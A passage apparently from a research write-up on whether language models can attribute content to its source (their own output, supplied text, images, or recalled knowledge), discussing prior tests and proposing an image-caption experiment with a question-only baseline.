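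The result after a whole block of pairs suggests models are not good at this check. If "outside" and "the model" were the only possible answers, the accuracies given earlier mean the models attributed 52% of their own words and 66% of the supplied words to an outside source. They mostly favored one answer and distinguished the two cases only weakly, although attention could still access the evidence. Lindsey's pre-fill test is harder to pass by reading, because the forced word appears in the transcript as the model's own, so it can reveal a use of earlier activations that Ranjan and colleagues' test cannot.

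In Hua and colleagues' test, models relied more on the character of the content than on marker tokens to distinguish an image from a caption. Gemma's confusions show that such cues can fail, because a picture direction injected at the image tokens has the character and location of something seen, and the model reports it as seen.

Neither test includes recalled content as a possible answer. An experiment could add it by showing the model a photograph of a dog with the caption "Rex lives in Paris" and asking for the dog's color and the city and country where it lives. The color comes from the photograph, the city from the caption, and the country, France, from the model's weights. The model would then have to label each fact as coming from the image, the caption or neither. A classifier that sees only the questions should attempt the same task as a baseline, because the wording of a question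 can reveal the source. Questions about color, for example, usually concern pictures. To reduce such clues, the caption would have to give the color in some trials, and the photograph would have to show a sign naming the city or country in others.
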